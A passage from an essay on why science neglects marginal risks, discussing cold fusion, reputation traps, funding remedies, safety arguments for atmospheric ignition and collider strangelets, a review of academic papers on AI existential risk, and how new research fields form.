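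Caution can also spread without anyone choosing it. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor (2019) simulated 100 laboratories, half cautious and half inclined to take risks. In each round, the laboratories earned credit for successful projects. An old laboratory then closed, and a student from a laboratory with a lot of credit opened a new one in its place. Cautious projects succeeded 80 per cent of the time and earned one unit of credit. Risky projects succeeded less often, and some risk-taking laboratories never succeeded, but each success earned between 2 and 20 units.

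O'Connor found, to her surprise, that this process often favoured risk-takers. In one set of simulations, the average risky laboratory earned 0.5 units a round and the average cautious one 0.8, yet each type took over the community equally often. This happened because only the most successful laboratories placed their students, and those were usually lucky risk-takers. Fiercer competition favoured risk-takers further. This counts against the philosopher Kyle Stanford's suggestion that competition for jobs makes science more conservative, although O'Connor acknowledges that her model omits the pressure on young researchers to publish quickly. One of Bergstrom's students reasoned in line with the model, saying he was so likely to lose the competition for jobs that he might as well gamble.

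Risk-takers' advantage shrank when students could not inherit their adviser's success. A student of someone who documents salamanders can document more salamanders, but a student of Einstein cannot count on producing another theory of relativity. When O'Connor determined the success of risk-takers' students by chance, independently of their advisers' success, cautious laboratories tended to win. Marginal topics rarely have standard methods that a student could learn and reuse, so students who work on them probably inherit little of their adviser's success. O'Connor uses the simulation only to show that conservatism could arise this way and offers no evidence that it has.

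### Narrow and wide searches

Cautious science is often good science, but Currie (2019) argues in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* that it suits some problems and not others. He imagines the possible solutions to a problem as a landscape. In a "cold" search, researchers work methodically through the solutions close to what they already believe. In a "hot" search, they jump to distant ones. He defines a researcher's creativity as how likely she is to try a solution far from her prior expectations.

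A research community can search widely even if its members are cautious, provided they start from different places. It can also become more creative when an old assumption loses support. For over a century, palaeontologists divided dinosaurs into bird-hipped and lizard-hipped groups and placed each new fossil in one or the other. In 2017, Matthew Baron and his colleagues proposed a different family tree. Their critics could not confidently re-establish the old one, so palaeontologists could consider hypotheses that the old division had excluded.

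Currie thinks that modern science mostly encourages narrow searches. He builds on Stanford, who blames three historical changes: scientists came to depend on the approval of other professionals, governments began to award grants by peer review after the Second World War, and large laboratories made their leaders responsible for many people's careers. A shortage of jobs adds to the pressure. Currie cites an editorial in *Nature* which estimated that three or four in every hundred British PhD students would get a permanent university post.

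He argues that existential risks call for a wide search. Risks from new technologies are unprecedented and involve many interacting systems that nobody can isolate in a laboratory, and researchers do not know whether they have listed every possible source of danger. He therefore calls science badly adapted to studying existential risk, meaning that its incentives do not encourage the work the problem requires.

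Schneider (2020), in *Creativity in the social epistemology of science*, argues that remarks by the physicist Carlo Rovelli cast doubt on how widely Currie's account applies. Rovelli complained in 2018 that theoretical physicists too readily pursue arbitrary guesses instead of learning from theories that already work. If he is right, searching very widely can make a field worse. Currie's definition does not handle such a field well, since he admits that it does not clearly distinguish a creative search from a chaotic one. Schneider concludes that nobody yet understands well how creativity and conservatism affect the health of a science. That seems fair, and it does not undermine Currie's more modest point that researchers should not all look in the same place when they do not know where a danger might come from.

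### What the data show

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015), Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans looked for evidence that scientists benefit from caution. They used millions of biomedical abstracts to map which chemicals scientists had studied together. A paper counted as innovative if it introduced a new chemical or a new link between chemicals, and as traditional if it returned to a known one. Innovative papers were rarer and more likely to become highly cited, but the extra citations did not make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish. That risk is the weakest part of the estimate, because projects that failed to produce a paper do not appear in the data.

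In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan counted a paper as novel if it cited pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. The most novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited in the long run, but they took longer to be recognized and tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A committee that judges a young scientist on her last few years of work would therefore undervalue such papers.

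A researcher who studies a risk outside her own discipline is also likely to be cited less. Musser describes a 2025 study in *Nature* by Dashun Wang and his colleagues, who examined 26 million papers and 1.7 million American patents. Just over 7 per cent of papers by veterans of a discipline were among the 5 per cent most cited, compared with 2 per cent of papers by newcomers. The further researchers had moved from their usual subject, the worse their papers did. This penalty has grown over the decades, and it also affected scientists who switched to COVID-19 during the pandemic.

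Wang suspects that this "pivot penalty" arises because newcomers find a field hard to learn, as they engaged less with existing work in it. Prejudice against outsiders does not seem to be the main cause, since young scientists, who are unknown in every field, suffered as much as established ones. Nobody assigned the scientists to switch at random, so those who switched may have differed from those who stayed. Still, the result suggests that some early work on an unfamiliar risk will be poor because the researchers are new to the subject.

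Job security appears to make researchers bolder. Wang and another group followed 13,000 American academics in science and engineering. After getting tenure, those in laboratory subjects published at the same rate or faster. Mathematicians and economists published less, which Wang attributes to their branching out into riskier work. AI tools may have the opposite effect. In a study of 41 million papers that Musser also describes, scientists who used these tools published more than three times as many papers as those who did not, but the tools favoured established fields over new ideas.

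Nathan and Hyams (2022) asked scientists what they thought of dangerous technology, which none of the studies above did. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, they interviewed fifteen researchers for thirty to eighty minutes each. About half worked on AI and half on biotechnology, and four-fifths were in the United States. Many preferred building things to thinking about policy. One senior AI researcher said he found governance "boring and distressing" and would rather not think about it at all.

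Those who did care about catastrophic risk tended to present themselves as exceptions among their colleagues, and they often worried most about a neighboring field. Nathan and Hyams point out that this is unfortunate, because the people with the most early influence over a technology are then the least likely to ask where it leads. Money also drew people away from such questions. One interviewee described technically skilled people who took an interest in policy in Washington and then went back to research in California for the pay.

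One AI researcher's comments came closer to describing a marginal topic. He found work on AI safety from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, "very interesting", but said that most of the people behind it were not AI researchers and that only a small minority of his field took the worry about misaligned AI seriously. Nathan and Hyams interviewed fifteen people, too few to represent two fields, and do not claim otherwise. They submitted their paper in January 2021, so the interviews describe AI research before the current boom. The interviews do show that a topic can be neglected without being taboo, and raising its standing would do little to attract scientists who find it dull.

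### Cold fusion and the reputation trap

In some cases stigma deters researchers much more than boredom does. In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion in a simple apparatus at room temperature. They had loaded palladium, a metal, with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and measured more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could produce. They concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing, as nuclei do in the Sun. If they were right, the world had a new source of cheap, clean energy.

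Many laboratories tried and failed to reproduce Fleischmann and Pons's cold fusion results, including one group that used their own equipment. The pair had submitted a paper to *Nature* but withdrew it. A year after the journal first mentioned the subject, its editor, John Maddox, published an editorial headed "Farewell (Not Fond) to Cold Fusion".

A few researchers in Italy, Japan and the United States continued to study cold fusion. One Italian team moved its detectors under a mountain, where the rock blocks most of the cosmic rays that can produce stray neutrons, and still recorded occasional bursts of neutrons. When the US Department of Energy reviewed the field in 2004, about a third of its eighteen reviewers were at least somewhat convinced by the evidence for nuclear reactions, and one was completely convinced. Nearly all the reviewers advised funding agencies to consider well-designed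 proposals, but cold fusion researchers complain that no funding followed.

Price uses cold fusion to explain what he calls a *reputation trap*, a topic so discredited that anyone who examines it with an open mind loses standing. Most scientists stay away for fear of falling in, and nobody listens to the evidence of those who have already lost their reputations. Price thinks the reasoning is circular. Scientists ignore new positive results because they regard cold fusion as pseudoscience, and they regard it as pseudoscience because attempts to reproduce it failed in 1989. But a failed replication can justify only a provisional verdict, which later experiments might overturn.

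Price gives several examples of the trap. Two senior Swedish physicists proposed a mechanism for the effect in 2015, and the editors of a plasma physics journal declined to send their paper to reviewers. A physicist vetoed Price's own essay on the subject when it was being considered for a collection of Australian science writing. Carl Gotzmer, chief scientist at a US Navy laboratory, said that people had considered the topic "a career ender". Price is an advocate and does not compare these rejections with those of other weak papers, so it is hard to tell how many were deserved. Diamond found that scientists who wrote on polywater suffered a small but real loss of citations.

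Google then spent about $10 million on cold fusion research at several universities. The public learned of this only in 2019, when the researchers reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of the effect. However, they had not managed to create the conditions that advocates think it requires, such as packing enough hydrogen into the metal. The experiments therefore could not distinguish well between a real effect that needs those conditions and no effect. The researchers thought continued scepticism was justified but nobody could yet rule cold fusion out. They also developed instruments that measure heat reliably under extreme conditions, and learned more about metals that hold a lot of hydrogen.

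Other funders followed. The European Union awarded two grants totalling almost €10 million, and the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk projects held a workshop in October 2021. The workshop's organisers acknowledged that after more than thirty years the field still had no widely accepted, repeatable experiment and no sound theory. In 2023 the agency announced $10 million for eight projects to look for such an experiment. In 2025 Curtis Berlinguette, who had led the Google-funded team, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had fired deuterium at a palladium target, and that loading the metal with more deuterium had raised the rate of fusion by about 15 per cent. The device used vastly more energy than the fusion released. Fusion in metals has become a more respectable subject, but the 1989 claim that made it notorious is still unconfirmed.

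### Were the sceptics right?

Sceptics of cold fusion had good reasons in 1989. Deuterium nuclei repel each other strongly, and physicists knew of no way for palladium to overcome this at room temperature. Ordinary deuterium fusion also releases neutrons. Fusion that produced as much heat as Fleischmann and Pons reported should have released enough of them to kill anyone standing nearby. A believer had to suppose that fusion was occurring in a new way that released almost no neutrons.

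In his 2019 commentary on the Google project, the science writer Philip Ball, a former *Nature* editor, grouped cold fusion with polywater. Both were striking claims that conflicted with earlier experience and relied on effects that were hard to detect. Their defenders answered criticism with improvised excuses. Ball wrote that no convincing evidence for cold fusion had appeared since 1989. In 2016, *New Scientist* argued that private investors were welcome to gamble on cold fusion but that taxpayers should not.

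Price replies that the world badly needs clean energy, so cold fusion deserves serious attention if it has even a 5 per cent chance of being real. Most of his critics accepted the principle but thought the probability was far below 5 per cent. On their estimate, cold fusion matches the version of the ten-researcher example where everyone should stay on the mainstream approach.

Price's own forecasts give some support to his critics. His interest began in 2011, when the engineer Andrea Rossi claimed to have a cold fusion reactor that produced useful amounts of heat. That year, an Italian laboratory also reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. A physicist friend thought the neutrinos more believable, because respectable scientists had measured them. Price thought Rossi's claim conflicted less with known physics, and they bet a dinner on it. A badly connected optical cable turned out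 to have caused the neutrinos' apparent speed.

By late 2015 Price was hopeful about Rossi too. Swedish and Italian physicists had tested Rossi's reactor and reported large amounts of excess heat, and Tom Darden, a respectable American investor, had backed it. Price thought fraud or measurement error was still conceivable but increasingly unlikely, and he expected the field to be mainstream soon. The following spring, the expert appointed to judge a year-long trial in Florida reported that the reactor had produced many times the energy it used. Darden's company did not believe the result and refused to pay Rossi an $89 million success fee. Rossi sued, then settled out of court in 2017. Price attended a demonstration in Stockholm that November and was unconvinced. He later acknowledged evidence of dishonesty in Rossi's dealings with the company.

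He had also bet several critics that within three years either Rossi or an American company, Brillouin Energy, would have fairly convincing evidence of excess heat. In March 2019 he conceded on Rossi but still thought it "greatly more likely than not" that Brillouin had succeeded. A few months later, three physicists acting as judges all ruled against him.

Price lost a bet about whether to accept these claims, but the judges were more sympathetic to his view that the field was worth investigating. The two questions are connected, though. He argued that cold fusion easily cleared the 5 per cent bar because so many qualified people reported positive results, and he had relied on the same kind of testimony when he misjudged Rossi and Brillouin. In early 2022 he gave the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company, at least an 80 per cent chance of being true, mainly because he thought large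 errors unlikely and fraud very unlikely, almost the same reasoning he had applied to Rossi.

The sceptics were therefore right to reject the cold fusion claim, and the evidence since 1989 gives them no strong reason to change their minds. That doesn't mean they were right to penalise people for investigating it. Google's search cost ten million dollars, a small sum for a company of its size, and produced some useful science even though it didn't find cold fusion. Price accepts that reputation traps are useful in ordinary cases, because they stop scientists from constantly reopening settled questions. He objects to them where wrongly dismissing an idea would have serious consequences. But somebody still has to decide which discredited ideas deserve an exception, and Price's experience with Rossi shows how easily an intelligent and sympathetic outsider can choose badly.

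### Remedies

The models suggest several ways to reduce the disadvantages of unpopular work. Gross and Bergstrom mention journals that accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results, so a well-run study that fails still counts as a publication. Bergstrom would also like agencies to fund people instead of projects and judge the work afterwards. Simply raising the rewards for risky work that succeeds may achieve less. It exposes researchers to more uncertainty, which they dislike, and O'Connor's simulations suggest the effect may not last if students cannot repeat what their advisers did.

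Another suggestion is to award grants by lottery. Reviewers remove the unsound applications, then the funder draws lots among the rest, so that a committee cannot reject an idea merely for being odd. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for its Explorer grants since 2013, and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany later tried one. Lotteries reduce the reviewers' influence, but there is little evidence so far that they lead to better discoveries, which are rare and take years to recognise.

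The evidence for longer grants is stronger. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, studied biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which supports individual scientists for several years and tolerates early failure. These biologists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished colleagues on shorter government grants for specific projects. However, the institute chooses people it thinks are exceptionally promising, and the study's statistical matching may not have fully removed that advantage.

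None of these schemes deals directly with stigma. A scientist with a secure grant may still avoid a topic that would embarrass her. It can help if a highly respected scientist takes up the topic first. The best-known example is solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight into space. For years many climate scientists avoided the subject, partly because they feared that talk of a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay calling for research into spraying sulphur into the upper atmosphere. Some colleagues had opposed its publication. Crutzen still preferred emission cuts but saw little sign that governments would make them. Research grew quickly afterwards, and many scientists credit Crutzen, although worry about climate change was also growing at the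 time.

His standing did not settle the dispute. In 2024 Harvard researchers abandoned a small outdoor experiment after years of opposition. Some critics fear the consequences of the research, such as governments using geoengineering as an excuse for inaction, and a scientist's reputation does not address that fear.

Google's involvement had a similar effect on cold fusion, even though its researchers found nothing. The European Union cited Google's work when describing one of its grants, and Gotzmer said that the *Nature* paper had prompted his Navy laboratory to organise new experiments. A respected supporter can get a neglected idea tested, but their reputation is not evidence for the idea and can help a false one just as much. Polywater, for example, spread because eminent chemists took it up.

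Price planned Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in the spring of 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They hoped to use the standing of Cambridge and of their supporters to make neglected risks more respectable, so that scientists could find out which ones needed attention and which they could safely ignore. Three years later they won a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for a project that included a study of how scientific culture treats such risks.

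The organisers of the centre's 2017 workshop on the subject invited philosophers of science and researchers they called mavericks. These researchers worked on AI risk, geoengineering, cold fusion and the risks of nanotechnology, a field with its own history of exclusion. O'Connor's simulations grew out of the workshop, and Currie presented his account of creativity there. The centre clearly made it easier for academics to study why science neglects some risks. Its effect on the risks themselves is harder to measure, because AI in particular attracted attention for many other reasons in the same decade.

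## What separates productive speculation from speculation that paralyses?

Currie wants researchers to search widely for dangers, but a wide search turns up many unproductive ideas. He has also tried to work out what makes a speculation useful. Earlier philosophers had defined speculation by its relation to the evidence. Karl Popper admired bold hypotheses, which contradict accepted views and which many possible observations could refute. Peter Achinstein holds that a scientist speculates when she proposes something as possibly true without knowing that there is evidence for it.

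Currie objects that almost every scientific claim goes somewhat beyond its evidence, so these definitions give scientists little guidance about what to do with a speculation. He instead calls a hypothesis speculative when its purpose is to help inquiry along, for example by suggesting an experiment, opening a new question, showing that something is possible or connecting separate findings. How much evidence it needs depends on that purpose. A biologist who wants to show that a complex organ could have evolved gradually needs only a possible story. A palaeontologist who attributes the extinction of a leaf-eating animal to the spread of grassland needs good evidence of both events, because the purpose is to connect them.

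Szilard's idea of 1933 shows how the accounts differ. It defied expert opinion, as Popper recommended, but it was hard to refute, because ruling out one element left the others untested. By Achinstein's definition it was speculative because Szilard knew of no evidence for it. Currie would ask how the idea helped research, and it gave Szilard a particle to look for and a list of elements to test.

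Max Dresow applied Currie's approach to palaeontology in a 2024 essay. In 2011 Mark McMenamin proposed that a giant relative of the octopus had arranged a bed of fossil bones in Nevada. His colleagues laughed at him or ignored him, partly because they could do nothing with the idea except search for the animal's remains. Adolf Seilacher had more success with his claim that most of the strange organisms of the Ediacaran period, over 500 million years ago, shared a single body plan. Few palaeontologists fully accepted the claim, but it led the field to re-examine how these organisms lived, died and became fossils. Dresow admits that reputation also mattered, since Seilacher was the most famous palaeontologist in Germany.

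Judging speculation by its results doesn't help a researcher decide whether to begin, because there are no results yet. Dresow points out that sorting speculations into productive, idle and harmful ones does not explain what makes them so. A burst of new research is not a reliable sign that a speculation is productive, since polywater produced one too.

### From "if" to "then"

Speculation about technology can also distort decisions outside science. In *If and Then*, which discusses nanotechnology and proposals to enhance the human body, Nordmann (2007) accused ethicists of starting with a remote "if" and ending with a "then" that demands immediate attention. For example, it is reasonable to say that if medicine could ever stop ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. But dropping the "if" implies that anyone who doubts the research today is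 already complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

Nordmann considered ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not waste on implausible futures. He contrasted such futures with global warming, where the public and politicians first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

One of Nordmann's targets was a set of workshop notes on devices that let paralysed people spell words using brain activity. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and the notes suggested that similar progress might bring them close to the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann saw no reason to assume progress would continue at that rate. In 2023 two American teams reported in *Nature* that brain implants had let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation, so the forecast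 was too optimistic but not absurd. But the implants decoded attempts to speak, which fits Nordmann's narrower point that such devices are not a step towards reading thoughts.

He also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for arguing that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050 because nobody could rule it out. Nordmann was right that this is a weak reason, since the same is true of a great many things. But AI has improved so much since 2007 that far fewer people would now call the possibility incredible, so finding an idea incredible is a poor reason to ignore it.

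Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She called the issue a red herring, because ethicists should concentrate on what is most valuable, whether or not it is speculative. In 2010 Armin Grunwald proposed that the work Nordmann disliked should become an exploratory philosophy of nanotechnology instead of a speculative ethics. *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics* (Rueda, 2023) draws a similar distinction. It argues that speculative ethics, which explores "what if?" questions, can improve moral theory, but that practical decisions call for anticipatory ethics, which combines ethical analysis with systematic study of where a technology may be heading. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation lets people ask questions that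 might otherwise go unasked.

Roache's reply refutes the case for a complete ban, but her alternative is hard to apply. To know which work is most valuable, an ethicist needs some idea of how likely each scenario is, which nobody has. Nordmann's climate example is more helpful because it suggests checking the "if" before debating the "then". His criticism applies to people who skip that check, so it does not cover researchers whose work is to do it.

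### Two ways to get stuck

Speculation can stall because people think of new scenarios faster than they can rule out old ones. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained in 1979 that when biologists had to give up one story about why a trait evolved, they usually replaced it with another of the same kind. The biologists accepted such stories so easily that the evidence hardly helped them choose one.

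The dispute over sending messages to extraterrestrials has stalled in a similar way. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* reports that around 2005 some members of the community that listens for alien signals began to favour sending messages, while others feared attracting a hostile civilisation. An international committee drafted principles in 2007, but nobody adopted them. Scientists debated the question at conferences in 2010 and 2015 without resolving it. Supporters argue that aliens could probably detect Earth's ordinary radio signals anyway, a claim that is open to calculation. But nobody can calculate what aliens would want, and a friendly civilisation is as easy to imagine as a hostile one.

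Researchers can also get stuck by demanding certainty before they start. Some archaeologists have held that their colleagues should only document what they dig up and leave larger questions about past societies for later. In the study of animal behaviour, there is a rule to prefer the simplest explanation of what an animal does. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick objects that researchers who never consider more sophisticated explanations are unlikely to discover subtle abilities. Researchers who will not study a danger until they have evidence for it may never get that evidence.

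### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The physicists who built the first atomic bombs avoided both traps when they asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They could not settle the question by experiment, because a positive result would kill everyone, but they could describe exactly how the disaster would happen. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb fused some of them, and the energy heated the surrounding air enough to fuse others, the reaction might spread around the world.

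Whether it would spread depended on how quickly the burning air gained energy from fusion and how quickly it lost energy. At such temperatures the air contains free electrons, which give off radiation when they pass close to nuclei, and the radiation carries energy away. The physicists could therefore calculate a safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy produced.

If the factor is above 1 at every temperature, the burning air always cools and the reaction dies out.

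Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted very readily, which would make ignition easier, and still found that energy losses exceeded gains. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, to a factor of only about 1.6 at roughly a hundred billion degrees. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken far larger bombs than anyone was then considering, and even then the electrons would have lost further energy through collisions with light. The three physicists still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

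Accounts conflict on how the wartime scientists judged the risk. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, had told her he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a figure and said ignition was "simply impossible". AI Impacts tends to believe Buck, because Compton never disputed her story in the three years before he died. With 2.3 billion people alive, a chance of three in a million amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths.

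Bethe's version fits the calculation better, because a safety factor of 1.6 is not a probability. If the physics is right, the air would not burn even if the explosion were repeated a million times. Three in a million makes sense only as a measure of how far Compton distrusted the physics, and that number could not come from the calculation.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, the year before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine that smashes atomic nuclei together. After press reports that the collider might destroy the Earth, the laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to examine the danger. They concentrated on strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing particles called strange quarks. In the worst case, a strangelet would turn ordinary matter into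 strange matter on contact, much as people had once feared polywater would convert ordinary water.

The committee argued from theory that this would not happen, and supported the argument by pointing out that the Moon has survived billions of years of bombardment by cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Porto had used the same kind of argument against polywater. The Moon's survival implied an upper limit on the chance of disaster of between 1 in 100,000 and 2 in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions. A separate group, whose report CERN published, used how often stars explode to derive a limit of 2 in 100 million, which they called safe and stringent.

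The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed. With about 6 billion people alive, a chance of 2 in 100 million meant 120 expected deaths, and nobody would have allowed the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He proposed a limit of one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year, and a far lower one if future generations counted. He also wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help set acceptable limits well in advance. The Brookhaven committee had called its own bounds on the risk comfortable in a first draft, but in the final version it declined to say what risk was acceptable.

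The committee's smallest figure was for a different disaster, in which empty space collapses into a more stable state. It put the chance below 2 in 10³⁶ because past cosmic-ray collisions had been harmless. AI Impacts doubts this argument because a collapse would have left nobody to observe it, so people would see a harmless history even if collapses were common. The Moon's continued existence is better evidence, because humans might well have survived its destruction and noticed.

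Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg have shown why tiny figures like this deserve suspicion. Let *X* be the disaster and let *A* mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|¬*A*) × *P*(¬*A*).

The first part is the risk that remains if the argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is. A safety report usually estimates only *P*(*X*|*A*).

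Suppose an argument, if sound, puts the risk of a disaster at 2 in 100 million. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. (The last two numbers are invented.) The possibility of a flaw then adds 10 in 100 million to the risk, five times the argument's estimate, and the total is about 12 in 100 million. If the physicists refine the argument until its estimate is a thousand times smaller, the total falls only to about 10 in 100 million.

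Finding a second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses would help more. If each argument independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million. The arguments from the Moon and from exploding stars are not fully independent, because both assume that collisions in nature resemble those in the collider. The committee's theoretical argument was therefore a valuable addition.

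No single argument could have met Kent's limit, because nobody can be so sure of an argument that the chance of a mistake is one in a quadrillion. Taken literally, his standard would stop almost any experiment for which somebody could imagine a catastrophe. The formula partly solves this problem, because a flaw in the safety argument does not make the disaster likely. If the argument fails, the disaster is as probable as people had reason to believe without it. That probability may already be tiny for a far-fetched danger, although nobody can measure it. The formula applies equally to arguments that a danger is real, which can also contain mistakes.

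### Four tests for a speculative risk

Ignition and strangelets shared several features that made them easier to study than aliens' intentions, and these features suggest four questions to ask before starting work.

| Question | Ignition of the atmosphere | Strangelets | Messages to aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| How would the harm happen? | Burning nitrogen heats the air around it | A strangelet converts the matter it touches | A hostile civilisation receives a message and attacks |
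| What can researchers measure or calculate along the way? | Energy lost compared with energy produced | How often similar collisions happen in nature | How easily aliens could detect Earth already |
| What result would end the work? | Losses exceed gains at every temperature | The Moon has survived enough similar collisions | None that both sides accept |
| What would they learn if the danger were not real? | How very hot matter behaves | How matter behaves in violent collisions | How far radio signals carry |

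If researchers explain how a harm would come about, other people can look for the step that fails. Measuring the intermediate steps lets them learn whether a disaster is possible without waiting for it to happen. Researchers should also say in advance what result would end the work, because otherwise they can find a reason to dismiss each failure, as polywater's defenders did. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, they lose less when the research has taught them something useful anyway, as Google's work on cold fusion did.

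Szilard's idea passed all four tests in 1933, when he had almost no support. If all ninety-two elements had failed, he would have had to give up, but the survey would still have been useful to other physicists. Polywater also passed, so the tests pick out ideas that researchers can settle, whether those ideas are true or false. A danger that fails a test may still be real, but researchers should look for something to measure before they write more scenarios.

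### Eighty-one papers on AI

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) provide a large sample of speculative work to try these tests on. They reviewed academic papers on existential risk from AI, looking for the assumptions that made each imagined future seem plausible. On 27 September 2024 they searched the Scopus and Web of Science databases for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 items, or 188 after removing duplicates. They read the abstracts, then read in full the 110 that seemed relevant, and kept the 81 that met their criteria. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81.

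Few of the reviewed papers explained clearly how AI would cause harm. Many defined dangerous AI by its consciousness, sentience or autonomy and assumed that more computing power would eventually produce these qualities, but an AI system might do great damage without being conscious. In one of the papers, the philosopher Leonard Dung was more specific. He suggested that a dangerous system would have to surpass humans in strategically important areas such as planning, persuasion and hacking, and researchers can measure at least some of those abilities.

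Probabilities were much easier to find. One author put the chance of AI with general human-level abilities within a few years at 5 per cent, and another paper estimated that a certain type of AI system could cut the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues warn that such figures make guesses look precise. A probability for the whole catastrophe also gives researchers nothing to measure along the way, and the reviewers found little agreement about what warning signs to look for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of concern about AI, suggested that clear evidence might appear only within two years of the event, which would leave researchers very little time to use it.

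A sceptical paper in the sample, by David Thorstad, does better on the tests. He argued that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, would require growth that is unlikely given the physical limits on hardware and the falling productivity of research. He may be wrong, but others can check his claims against data, which could count for or against the danger. In another paper, Ondrej Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky propose basing AI safety on rights such as the right to life and to security. Because a self-driving car could also violate these rights, their proposal would be useful even if superhuman AI never arrived.

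Bareis and colleagues believe that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, or reduce them to a manageable number of scenarios. They recommend paying less attention to the worst possible outcomes and more to the companies, infrastructure and politics on which any future AI depends, which almost none of the papers discussed. That would give researchers more to observe. But treating each scenario as a single untestable claim is too pessimistic, because researchers can test some of its steps, as Thorstad's paper shows.

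The review is a better guide to how academics wrote about AI risk than to how large the risk is. For most findings, it reports only that "many" or "few" papers did something, so readers cannot tell how common each fault was. It acknowledges that its two databases do not cover all publications or all scientific views. The search also stopped in September 2024, and its terms narrowed the sample further. It would have missed an experiment on whether AI systems deceive their users if the paper never mentioned extinction or catastrophe, so it was likely to favour papers about a whole catastrophic scenario over papers about a measurable part of one.

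Bareis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the futures in these papers are "wishful worries" more than plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise, which is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. Finding that 81 papers mostly argue badly for a danger is a reason to give those papers little weight, but it is almost no evidence about arguments made elsewhere. A reviewer in 1938 would have been just as unimpressed by the case for nuclear chain reactions, which turned out to be possible.

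## How does a marginal topic become a research field?

A speculative idea needs people with the time, skill and money to test it. Szilard worked on the chain reaction for five years and could not raise £2,000. In *field consolidation*, scattered researchers come to share methods, venues, funding and training, so the work no longer depends on a few persistent individuals.

Law and economics, which uses economic theory to analyse legal rules, went through most of the usual steps. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) traces it to a small group at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Their method was easy to borrow. A later dean of Chicago's law school joked that he got tenure by telling bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

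The legal scholar Henry Manne then organised much of what the new subject lacked. He ran several-week seminars that taught economics to law professors, held conferences where they could meet, and founded the first law-school centre on the subject. He also raised money for fellowships that paid for economics students to attend law school. Of the 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts, where they could train students. By 1990, 40 per cent of US federal judges had attended one of his seminars. The John M. Olin Foundation paid for programmes at several elite law schools in the 1980s, and other schools felt they had to keep up.

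Muehlhauser, who was advising a foundation on how to support new fields, concluded that funders have tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships and professorships, and that these often work. But he chose his cases partly because good histories of them existed, and people write more histories of fields that succeed.

### Movements among scholars

The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, compare the growth of new fields to that of political movements. They define an intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme despite resistance from other scholars. Their theory consists of four propositions:

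1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main tendencies of their discipline.
2. It is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to key resources, such as funding, jobs and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more access it has to places where members can spend time with potential recruits, such as laboratories, conferences and university departments.
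4. Its success depends on whether members present their ideas in ways that speak to the concerns of people already in the field.

Manne's seminars are a good example of the third proposition. The first proposition fits AI alignment. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that established academics brought the topic to mainstream machine-learning researchers.

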